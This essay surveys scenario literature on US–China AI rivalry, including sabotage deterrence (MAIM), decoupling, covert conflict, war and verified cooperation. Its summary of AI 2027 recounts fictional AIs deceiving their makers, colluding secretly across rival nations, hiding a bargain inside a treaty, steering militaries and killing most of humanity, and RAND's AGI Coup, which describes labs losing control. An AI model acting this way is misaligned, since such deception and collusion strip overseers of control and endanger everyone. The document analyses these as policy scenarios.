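# Managed rivalry, mutual deterrence and war between great powers in AI scenarios

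## The great-power states between open race and cooperation

In discussions of the future of artificial intelligence (AI), a great-power state is a lasting pattern of relations between the leading AI powers, currently the United States and China. "State" here means a condition, as in "state of war". Many writers describe only a race, in which both countries build AI as fast as they can, and a deal, in which they agree to slow down or stop. Other conditions fall between or beyond these two, including shaky truces, threats of sabotage, the splitting of the two economies, covert attacks and open war. The differences matter beyond diplomacy because they affect how fast AI laboratories work, how much they hide and how long they spend on safety.

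### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecaster puts a probability on a defined event, say one chance in twenty that China blockades Taiwan before 2029. A scenario writer supposes that certain things are true and works out what would follow. The UK Government Office for Science used this second method in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). It picked six important, hard-to-predict factors, gave each a scale from 1 to 5, and combined the scores into five stories about the year 2030. It put no likelihoods on the stories and expects the real future to mix elements of all of them. Scenarios can't be scored the way forecasts can. Every detail a writer adds makes the whole story less probable, though often more convincing.

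One of the six factors is global cooperation. At the bottom of its scale, rivalry over the most powerful and most militarised AI leads to conflict and disrupts supply chains. At the top, countries agree on shared standards for governing AI but still compete and build it into their armed forces.

Relations between Washington and Beijing get this much attention partly because they are much harder to extrapolate than trends in computing power. In *U.S.-China Relations for the 2030s* (Chivvis, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), a collection from the US think tank the Carnegie Endowment, the China specialist Evan Medeiros describes five futures that range from joint leadership of the world to a new cold war with occasional fighting. A serious military crisis could lead to two of them, either by frightening both sides into restraint, as the Cuban missile crisis did, or by pushing them into lasting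 hostility. Medeiros thinks the outcome would depend on the leaders and on domestic politics.

### Compute, superintelligence and the decisive lead

*Compute* is the computing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give AI chips a strategic importance similar to that of uranium in the nuclear age, when governments fought to control it. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.) *Superintelligence* is AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Writers often distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly the human level across a wide range of tasks.

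An *intelligence explosion* is the rapid progress that results when AI does the research that improves AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which in theory equals the labour of a million researchers. Progress would speed up by far less, because researchers also need chips for their experiments and have to wait for results, but even a tenfold gain would fit ten years of AI development into one. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them and are on track to automate most AI research within a few years.

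Many strategists fear, or hope, that an intelligence explosion would give one country a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014 to mean a lead sufficient for "complete world domination", as quoted in *counter considerations on ai arms races*. Hendrycks and his co-authors also describe a smaller advantage, with which a country might subdue its rivals in most respects but still be deterred by their nuclear weapons. Under what they call a "strategic monopoly", even those weapons would no longer protect the rivals.

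Analysts disagree about how easily AI could give a country such a lead. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a government would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and could fail. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, Ryan Hass expects the United States and China to stay roughly level, with neither likely to gain a decisive edge. But believing that AI offers a decisive lead can change behaviour even if the belief is wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government after the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI favoured the first mover advocated a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual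 procedures.

### Nuclear deterrence and the chip factories

Much of the thinking about AI rivalry borrows from nuclear strategy. Under *mutual assured destruction*, neither of two nuclear powers attacks because each knows the other would destroy it in return. This works only if each has a *second-strike* capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack, for instance on hidden submarines or mobile launchers, to destroy the attacker. Missile defences can undermine this. If one country could strike first and then shoot down the few missiles the other had left, the other could no longer deter it, and would have reason to build many more missiles or to fire early in a crisis before losing them. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 to limit their missile defences to two sites each, later one, deliberately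 leaving themselves vulnerable. The United States left the treaty in 2002. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry that advanced AI could bring the problem back by locating hidden submarines or making a missile shield work.

American companies such as Nvidia design most of the best AI chips, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them, largely in Taiwan. China claims Taiwan and has never renounced the use of force to take it. The United States is Taiwan's main military backer and also bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. A war over Taiwan would therefore threaten the supply of chips that AI development depends on, in the United States as much as elsewhere.

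### One breakthrough in seven settings

Suppose a US laboratory fully automates AI research. Its systems choose the experiments, run them and build their own successors, and progress speeds up tenfold. Chinese intelligence learns of this within weeks, and China's best laboratory is six months behind. Nobody knows how Beijing would react, but this hypothetical case shows why it might be alarmed. In six months the American laboratory would make as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace, and it would still be pulling ahead when the Chinese laboratory automated its own research.

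In an *open race*, the rivals build AI as fast as they can, with no agreed limits. Fear of coming second starts the race and keeps it going, since a country that slows down alone falls behind. In this scenario, Beijing pools the country's chips and best researchers, orders its laboratories to automate research at once and drops any safety test that takes weeks. Both sides hide their results. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that officials in this position might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of the AI if the alternative were falling behind. Sarah Kreps, however, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and the RAND research institute, that faster AGI development could improve strategic stability.

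*Managed rivalry* is competition that truces, talks and limited rules keep from becoming open confrontation. In its everyday form, which Medeiros calls muddling through, the two governments do just enough, often at the last minute, to avoid a clash. Its calmest form is *détente*, a word that recalls the US–Soviet thaw of the 1970s. The rivals still compete, but they talk regularly and reach limited agreements. According to Medeiros, détente comes about when both sides recognise that the relationship is drifting towards war, and it lasts only while both countries have domestic support for restraint.

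Beijing still speeds up its own programme in this setting. But Chinese officials can also use something like the AI safety channel reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) to ask what the American system can do and who can switch it off. They might propose a *guardrail agreement*, a narrow agreement on one danger, such as a promise that neither country will let such a system control nuclear weapons. These measures hardly change the pace of research, but they make a frightened government less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

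Under *mutual sabotage deterrence*, each side holds back because the other could disable its AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think it already describes the AI powers' situation. In such a scenario, Beijing privately warns Washington that it will disable an American laboratory's data centres if the automated research there continues at full speed, perhaps after a harmless intrusion that proves it can. The laboratory slows down, or lets the Chinese government see enough to calm it. The arrangement lasts as long as each side can find and reach the other's projects, so a well-hidden laboratory is more dangerous here than a visible one.

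*Decoupling*, the separation of two countries' technology supply chains, markets and research, works more slowly. Governments bring it about through export controls, sanctions and self-reliance policies, usually because they fear that a rival could exploit their dependence. It tends to last, since companies that grow up behind the barriers have an interest in keeping them. On hearing of the breakthrough, Beijing bars American AI services, invests heavily in Chinese chipmakers, keeps its scientists at home and withholds materials that US industry needs. These measures don't stop the laboratory, but over several years they make China harder to pressure and leave each government knowing less about what the other is building.

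*Covert conflict* begins when governments carry out, and deny, the sort of attack that deterrence only threatens. They use *gray-zone actions*, hostile acts below the level of armed attack, such as cyber intrusion, secret sabotage or coercive patrols. In one such scenario, Chinese agents copy the weights of the American model, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and the cooling in one of the laboratory's data centres begins to fail for reasons its engineers cannot find. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, is a precedent. The danger is that each side answers the last blow with a harder one, and so climbs the *escalation ladder*, the ranking of hostile steps from mild to severe. As secrecy tightens, it becomes harder to tell sabotage from an ordinary malfunction. Other countries would be tempted too. The CNAS researchers, for example, advise Washington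 to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

The breakthrough itself could lead to war. A *preventive attack* is one that a country makes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a staunch pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In this scenario, Beijing decides that its chance will be gone in six months, and either fires missiles at the data centres or blockades Taiwan to cut off the laboratory's next chips. A blockade would work more slowly, because the chips already installed in America would keep running. Fighting could also break out over Taiwan for older reasons that have little to do with AI, and writers most often place the *war branch*,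 the path of a scenario in which armed conflict begins, there. The laboratory would then probably end up working for the US military, with less time for safety and fewer outsiders able to check it.

*Verified cooperation* requires the most from both countries. They accept limits on dangerous AI work, and each has a means of *verification*, or checking that the other is keeping the agreement. The American laboratory reports its breakthrough, and inspectors or monitoring devices confirm that the automated research stays within the agreed limits. China leaves its own version switched off because it can see that it loses nothing by waiting. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that a voluntary halt would last, because without verification each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would carry on. Even in the most cooperative of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios,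 allies that adopt common safety standards have trouble confirming who complies.

### Several states at once

Medeiros describes his scenarios as ideal types that are not mutually exclusive, and the same is true of the states above. Several of these states overlapped in November 2026. On 16 November, the US government issued rules against a loophole that let Chinese companies rent advanced American chips in third countries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Overseas data centres that serve companies in China must now identify their end users. This act of decoupling came on the day President Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping. They met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year, under a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. Earlier meetings had also produced an agreement to communicate better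 about AI risks, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Managed rivalry and decoupling therefore took place in the same week, while companies in both countries continued to build more capable models.

These states also affect one another. The US Commerce Department was slow to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If he was right, the truce was slowing the decoupling. New chip controls can also sour a summit, and a discovered theft can end a round of talks. A Chinese leadership facing the automated laboratory might well put careful questions to Washington through the AI channel while its agents copied the model's weights, and the talks would then depend on whether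 anyone caught them.

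## How published AI scenarios depict US–China relations

Most scenarios about advanced AI begin with a race between the United States and China and end with one side winning, a sweeping treaty or a catastrophe. Few focus on years of tense but tolerable competition, which is roughly what the two countries have had since 2022. This is partly because of how the writers chose their stories.

### How the writers chose their scenarios

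The largest set of scenarios comes from RAND. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight futures, most of them set after the arrival of AGI. The futures differ in how centralised AGI development is (a single actor leads, or several race closely) and in who gains from it (the United States, its adversaries, neither, or nobody because development stops). The researchers read the existing literature, drafted a few scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers, and then revised them. They looked for the futures with the largest consequences, even unlikely ones. They warn that the scenarios may give too much weight to technical factors because they interviewed mainly AI experts.

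The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, states its position more openly. It expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to escape human control and probably cause extinction. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four scenarios, based partly on other people's proposals, and use them to organise about 400 research questions. They favour one, a worldwide halt, and call the other three "reckless and dangerous".

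In *Superpowers and AGI*, written for CNAS, Jacob Stokes assumes that AGI is near or already here and divides its emergence into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it and the other doesn't, and both have it. He asks what choices Washington and Beijing would face in each phase rather than telling a story.

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios with two endings each, drawing on published evidence such as Epoch AI's work on how AI improves with scale and the International AI Safety Report. In one scenario, Plateau, AI reaches its technical limits and settles into useful but narrow jobs, so the question of who gets AGI first never arises. The scenario's 2026 models still struggle with basic reasoning, but real models are already well past that.

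### Races and their winners

In RAND's Cold War 2, the United States and China both lead AI development. Each tries and fails to keep research and resources from the other, so they end up with roughly equivalent AGI. Pavel and colleagues count this as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States loses its clear economic and military edge. The scenario requires both that the ingredients of AGI have spread widely enough for China to get them and that building it still costs so much that only large firms and states can afford it. Both governments then keep racing out of fear, since neither thinks it can let the other gain an advantage.

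In Cold War 2, a scenario by Pavel and colleagues, the United States and China develop AGI as fast as they can and put it into drones, submarines and cyber weapons. They also compete for influence by locking other nations into American or Chinese systems. Little room remains for cooperation on safety, and the two countries' standards drift apart. Around Taiwan and in the South China Sea, where more and more ships and aircraft are uncrewed, a malfunction could look like an attack. Pavel and colleagues suggest that more openness about AI development and talks between non-governmental experts (Track Two diplomacy) could lower the danger. With those two measures, the scenario would be a form of managed rivalry, but they did not write that version.

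The New '90s recalls the decade after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no equal. AI in this scenario favours attackers, because it is much better at finding security holes than at fixing them. The US government therefore decides against letting the technology spread and takes direct control of its development, working unusually closely with the companies. Foreign competitors build AGI more than a year later and put it to use several years later. China may lag because export controls deprived it of compute, or because tight security stopped it from stealing American models. Research in biology, materials and manufacturing speeds up, the economy grows quickly, and Washington decides who else may use the best systems. For this to happen, researchers have to solve the problem of controlling AGI, the United States has to need little from other countries, and its rivals have to be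 too weak to challenge it. Pavel and colleagues admit that history offers weaker analogies for this scenario than for their others.

The other RAND scenarios have different winners. In Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads, the United States gets ahead together with its allies, who help it deny chips to China and Russia. In Authoritarian Advantage, AGI strengthens surveillance and state planning, and China gains influence abroad by offering surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared compute. Meanwhile, unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States. In The Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap and spreads to companies, criminals and political radicals, and governments in general lose power. In The AGI Coup, a few companies race so hastily that they lose control of their AI systems, which gradually come to run much of the world.

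Barnett and Scher would probably consider The New '90s wishful. Their US National Project has much the same goal. The US government secures the laboratories, restricts exports, then helps lead a national programme to automate AI research and build superintelligence. If the project works, the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage and can shut down every competing project. To succeed, it must keep a long lead, avoid sabotage and theft, stay in control through an intelligence explosion and turn better technology into lasting power. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of war and of losing control of the AI as high. They think the project could grow out of Light-Touch, their name for the situation in 2025, when governments mostly left AI companies alone. They don't expect Light-Touch to last, because a government is unlikely to stay out of the AI industry once AI can design weapons.

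Nearly all these scenarios assume that China is also racing to build AGI. Stokes is less sure. He examines Chinese policy from four perspectives and concludes that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but that it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's and may never do so. If he is right, a US laboratory could get close to AGI while China was still concentrating on factories and useful products, and Beijing would become alarmed late and suddenly. He also warns that if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight, the phases could blur and neither government might know which one it was in.

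### Halts and the problem of cheating

In The Corked Bottle, an accident, such as a large AI malfunction that damages critical infrastructure, frightens governments into a treaty. The United States and China agree to restrict AGI development and let international monitors into their data centres, somewhat as countries accepted inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both then cheat, each continuing to fund powerful AI because the other might be doing so. Because monitoring is patchy, each watches the other for indirect signs of cheating, such as a burst of scientific breakthroughs or unexplained economic growth.

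Pavel and colleagues classify this as a halt, though they describe a slowdown with secret programmes behind it. Doubts about the technology also help to sustain the slowdown, because both militaries want to use advanced AI but neither has a good way to test its reliability. Development is slower than in a race and deployment more careful, but secrecy is greater, and either country could break out at any time. The scenario also requires the accident to happen early, before AGI spreads, and AGI to remain expensive. Otherwise a treaty between the few states that can build it would be pointless.

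Barnett and Scher think a halt to dangerous AI development could be made to hold. They distinguish the Off Switch, the legal, technical and institutional machinery for shutting down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world, from the Halt, a moratorium that would use this machinery and might last decades while researchers learn how to build such systems safely. They argue that governments that disagree about the risk of extinction could still build the Off Switch together, because the same monitoring would help against terrorists and the spread of dangerous capabilities. They rate the risks of war, misuse and loss of control on this path as low. They rate the risk of bad lock-in, in which the world gets stuck under harmful rulers or values, as medium, since governments could abuse a global power to shut down AI.

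RAND's The Corked Bottle and MIRI's Halt start from a similar agreement but reach different results. In The Corked Bottle, mutual suspicion survives the treaty because nobody can properly check compliance, whereas the Halt needs checks good enough to remove that suspicion. Barnett and Scher's open research questions still include how to monitor chips well enough to enforce a halt.

### Sabotage and attack

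Barnett and Scher's last scenario, Threat of Sabotage, is a form of mutual sabotage deterrence that resembles the MAIM of Hendrycks and his co-authors. It could begin during Light-Touch or a US National Project, once rivals become worried and if the laboratories' security is weak enough to make sabotage a credible threat. It lasts only if each side can notice the other's progress and interrupt it before the other gains a decisive advantage. Security therefore has to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in a rival state. Barnett and Scher call the scenario's stability ambiguous. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium, because development slows down, and the risk of war as high. They see a possible way out, since countries that watch each other this closely may end up with something like an Off Switch.

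RAND's war scenario, Mushroom Cloud Computing, starts much like The New '90s, with the United States pulling ahead and denying China advanced chips. But China's leaders fear economic strangulation, expect their position to get worse, and step up their efforts to take Taiwan, perhaps by threatening to invade. Pavel and colleagues compare them with the Japanese leaders of 1941, who attacked Pearl Harbor because they preferred war to decline under American sanctions. The same reasoning would apply as long as China's leaders believed AGI was decisive, even if it wasn't. Unlike the Japan of 1941, China has nuclear weapons and an economy closely tied to the rest of the world, both of which might restrain it. An attack would also make sense only if seizing a few key points in the supply chain could stop American AI.

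The two scenarios differ mainly in whether Beijing accepts falling behind. The RAND set does not include an assessment of which is more realistic, although the whole American strategy in The New '90s depends on the answer.

### From theft to treaty in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells one story month by month, then splits into two endings. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads, and a Chinese one, DeepCent, follows. Over two years, AI takes over more and more coding, and Beijing gathers its best researchers around DeepCent. Relations then turn openly hostile early in 2027.

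In February, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. The company detects the theft, and the President responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do little damage because China has moved much of its compute to one hardened site with no outside connections. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. The White House adds soldiers and intelligence officers to OpenBrain's security team, and by May anyone who works on its models needs a security clearance. Some employees who worry about AI safety lose their jobs because officials fear they might leak.

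By August in *AI 2027*, American companies hold 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, including OpenBrain's 20 per cent. China has 10 per cent, nearly all of it used by DeepCent. DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, but the gap will probably grow because AI speeds up research 25-fold at OpenBrain and tenfold at DeepCent. The White House considers taking data centres from weaker American companies and giving them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share to 50 per cent. It also asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres. In Beijing, doves want to try harder to steal OpenBrain's model weights again, while hawks want to move against Taiwan, where TSMC still makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips. China expects to lose and approaches American diplomats about arms control, but makes no progress because Washington would rather extend its lead.

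In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest AI, Agent-4, is working against them, and someone leaks the warning to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, they vote 6–4 to continue because OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is so close behind. The Chinese leader, by now afraid of the AI as well as the Americans, offers unprecedented concessions for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees. The AIs on each side persuade their own military to arm against the other side. In 2029 the two governments sign a treaty to replace the rival systems with a single, jointly designed AI meant to look after both countries. The rival AIs proposed this successor and built it to serve themselves, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

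In the other ending the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers and goes back to a weaker AI whose reasoning people can read. It loses its lead, but the government gives it the compute of its American competitors, leaving it with five times as much as DeepCent. China wants a mutual slowdown and considers war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss five options: doing nothing, going to war, pausing AI development, merging the two research programmes, or founding an international regulator. They end up doing nothing, because neither government wants to look as if it is giving in and neither trusts the technical means of checking the other. So the United States tightens export controls, and its cyberattacks slow Chinese progress by 25 per cent and later by 40 per cent. The President turns down a compromise and tries to win outright.

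In *AI 2027*, a summit in June 2028 fails after China refuses to let the Americans examine its AI, which they suspect of deceiving its makers. The Chinese AI is in fact disloyal, and the next month it secretly offers the American AI a bargain. The two AIs write a public treaty to conceal this bargain. The treaty requires both countries to replace their chips with new ones that can run only an AI built to enforce its terms. They replace the chips in stages so that neither country gains by backing out. The treaty averts war. Two years later, protests break out in China, the country's own AI sabotages the attempt to suppress them, and the Communist Party falls. A world government follows, in the United Nations' name but under American control.

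Kokotajlo and his co-authors conclude in a summary of *AI 2027* that the race will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". In their hopeful ending, a 2028 deal leads to China's surrender in 2030. Human diplomacy fails in both endings, at first because the leading country sees no reason to stop, and later, when the two are about level, because neither trusts the other. Throughout the scenario, the standard argument against pausing for safety is that a Chinese company is two months behind. OpenBrain's one real slowdown is possible only because it has spare compute.

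### The states that writers leave out

The table matches these works to the states of US–China relations described earlier and adds a row for dominance by one country or bloc, which ends the rivalry. "None" means that none of these works centres on that state. I leave out RAND's Wild Frontier, in which power shifts away from governments altogether.

| State | Pavel and colleagues | Barnett and Scher | *AI 2027* | CNAS |
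|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open race | Cold War 2; The AGI Coup | Light-Touch; US National Project | Most of 2027; race ending until 2029 | Phase in which both pursue AGI |
| Managed rivalry | None | None | A failed summit | Advice for all phases |
| Mutual sabotage deterrence | None | Threat of Sabotage | None | None |
| Decoupling | Background to several scenarios | Part of US National Project | Tighter chip controls | Advice to keep US technology out of Chinese AI |
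| Covert conflict | None | Possible if threats of sabotage fail | Theft of weights; cyberattacks | Advice to prepare to steal AGI |
| War | Mushroom Cloud Computing | A risk in every scenario | Planned, never fought | A risk of the race |
| Verified cooperation | The Corked Bottle, with weak checks | Off Switch and Halt | Treaties of 2028 and 2029 | None |
| Dominance | The New '90s; Authoritarian Advantage; Coalition of Democracies | US National Project, if it succeeds | Slowdown ending | Possible once only one state has AGI |

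Managed rivalry is the most obvious gap in the published scenarios. Stokes comes closest, because he thinks policymakers will have to live with the tension between rivalry and coordination instead of picking one. Medeiros's muddling through and détente scenarios, from the Carnegie collection, also depict managed rivalry, but he is a China specialist who began with the relationship between the two governments. Pavel and colleagues began with AGI and chose scenarios for their impact, and a ten-year truce doesn't look dramatic. They also considered an outcome in which the United States and its adversaries gain power proportionately over everyone else, which would have been the natural setting for a détente between two AI powers. They gave it no scenario because they thought such gains tend to favour one side.

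The diplomats in *AI 2027* consider five options, ranging from doing nothing to a merged research programme. None is a narrow agreement, such as a hotline for AI accidents. The real governments, however, began with a narrow agreement. In May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS.

War is less common in the scenarios than discussion of it suggests. *Mushroom Cloud Computing* ends at the threat to Taiwan and no war breaks out in *AI 2027*, so neither shows how a war would affect laboratories, chip supplies or safety work. Decoupling appears throughout the scenarios, mostly as a way for governments to slow a rival by tightening chip controls. The scenarios rarely cover how ten years of separation would affect the AI that each side builds.

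### Consistency and likelihood

A well-made scenario shows that a set of assumptions can hold together and what would follow from them, but evidence about whether they are true has to come from outside the story. Pavel and colleagues borrowed from assumption-based planning, a RAND technique in which planners list a plan's assumptions and then look for signposts, early signs that one of them is failing. Two of their scenarios depend on opposite assumptions about the cost of building AGI, which stays high in The Corked Bottle and falls in The Wild Frontier, so evidence about that cost can count against one of them. The 2028 treaty in *AI 2027* likewise depends on AIs that can design chips to enforce it. Without such AIs, the diplomats would be in the same position as in December 2027.

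The number of scenarios that depict an outcome does not measure how likely it is. War is one of the eight scenarios in the RAND set because the grid has a place for it, which does not make the chance of war one in eight. The sets are also not independent of one another. Pavel and colleagues cite both *AI 2027* and the strategy by Hendrycks and his co-authors. Barnett and Scher took their sabotage scenario from that strategy, and their US National Project from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which opens with a four-way race in early 2027, had help from Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both worked on *AI 2027*. Several scenarios may therefore contain the same race only because their writers read one another's work.

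*AI 2027* is a partial exception because it does aim to predict. It extrapolates trends in computing power and algorithms, and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome as well, so the two are not meant to be equally likely. They thought AI might advance up to five times faster or slower in 2027 than in their story, and they compare their task to predicting the course of a third world war. Trends in computing power are also little help in predicting how a president would answer a Chinese offer to pause.

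Scenarios are still useful. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable", and a vivid story can help correct that. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, urges governments to prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Exercises based on scenarios can also provide some evidence. When Predd and colleagues had participants play advisers to the US government after the arrival of AGI, they learned something about how advisers might react. Estimating how likely that situation is requires forecasts and the historical record.

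## The argument that threats of sabotage would restrain AI projects

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made the case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), based on the claim that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone. Researchers at RAND, MIRI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, soon raised objections, and Hendrycks answered them that September. The critics mostly accept that a rival's superintelligence could frighten governments, but they doubt that threats of sabotage would make the situation safer.

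### Why a rival would threaten sabotage

The argument begins with the country that is behind. Suppose a US laboratory is about to build superintelligence. If the laboratory keeps control, the US government could field new weapons faster than China could answer them, and might even find a way around China's nuclear deterrent. If the laboratory loses control, the AI endangers China as much as America. China's survival is at risk in both cases, so it doesn't need to know which will happen. The US would reason the same way about a Chinese project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that even the leader's allies would fear a loss of control. They also think that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

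The argument also depends on AI projects being vulnerable to attack. The most advanced AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Laboratories could fix some of these weaknesses, but companies in a close race are reluctant to divert time and money from research.

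Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder with five rungs. The first is espionage, to learn what the rival is building. The second is covert sabotage, such as interference with a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. The third is open cyberattacks, the fourth is physical attacks on data centres, and the fifth is broader hostilities that threaten targets unconnected with AI. A government could start at the lowest rung and stop as soon as the rival gave way.

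The three authors presented this as the situation AI powers are already in, but that claim has not held up well. In April 2025, David Abecassis asked in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* why governments were not already using threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, to stop AI progress. In 2026, Mazarr reported in his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither side seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed that they were ahead and would stay there, while most Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which using AI mattered as much as having the best model. By then, Hendrycks and Khoja had described the default differently, as "unstructured preemption", which MAIM would make steadier. On that version, MAIM is a policy that governments would have to adopt.

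### Measures to keep the threats stable

Most of the proposed measures aim to prevent surprise. Each government would make its escalation ladder known in advance, so that a rival could recognise a small act of sabotage as a warning rather than the start of a war. The governments would also discuss which AI projects they consider threatening, so that a harmless one, such as a hospital's diagnostic system, doesn't cause a crisis. Companies would build large data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to lead to general war.

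Inspections would also let each side check what the other's data centres are doing, perhaps with AI systems doing part of the work so that fewer secrets leak. Controls on chip smuggling would help too, because chips that governments lose track of can end up in projects that nobody is watching. Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to avoid hardening AI projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could take for a drastic escalation. They say that a minimal form of MAIM needs no treaty, but that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

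### Seeing the danger and drawing a line

Most of an AI project's progress takes place inside computers, where it is harder to observe than a missile in flight. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that intelligence on a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. MIRI points out that developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding security holes, and that a model can improve a good deal after its main training. A foreign government relying on spies would know even less.

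MIRI also argues that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of an attack to give governments leverage to demand inspections. But a government can't credibly threaten to punish a project that it can't detect, and it needs inspections to detect one. To get around this, it would have to threaten other targets, which is closer to blackmail than to arms control.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that intelligence agencies already have the job of spying on rival technology. Both points are true, but they don't resolve the circularity MIRI describes. Their better answer is that governments rarely accept intrusive checks without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage would provide one. This could work if espionage reveals enough to start the bargaining, but it would fail if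 a project were hidden so well that the rival never learned there was anything to bargain over.

A government with good information must still decide when to act. MIRI sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line, the point at which a rival's progress would trigger sabotage. The rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, and the other side must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. Hendrycks proposes drawing it at fully automated AI research, with thousands of AIs designing their own successors. MIRI objects that this is the last point at which anyone could react. It also expects "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps too small to justify an attack. Much of the coding in AI research is already automated, so full automation may well come in such steps.

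Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals would have time to interfere, citing projections that automated research would need months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't require a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested them. Delaney makes a similar point in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). No rule specifies what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot.

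These examples show that a vague line can deter, but they are less help with slow change. Both sides can recognise a blackout or an aircraft over the border, but nobody may be able to name the week in which AI research became fully automatic. MIRI would therefore move the line to something easier to count, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. That would make monitoring practical, but it would also delay many useful applications of AI, which Hendrycks and his co-authors had hoped to keep.

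### Delay, hardening and dispersal

Sabotage might slow a project without stopping it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. Attacks on hardware would have to reach many sites with different equipment and owners. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises, including one based on *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he calls the sample limited. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

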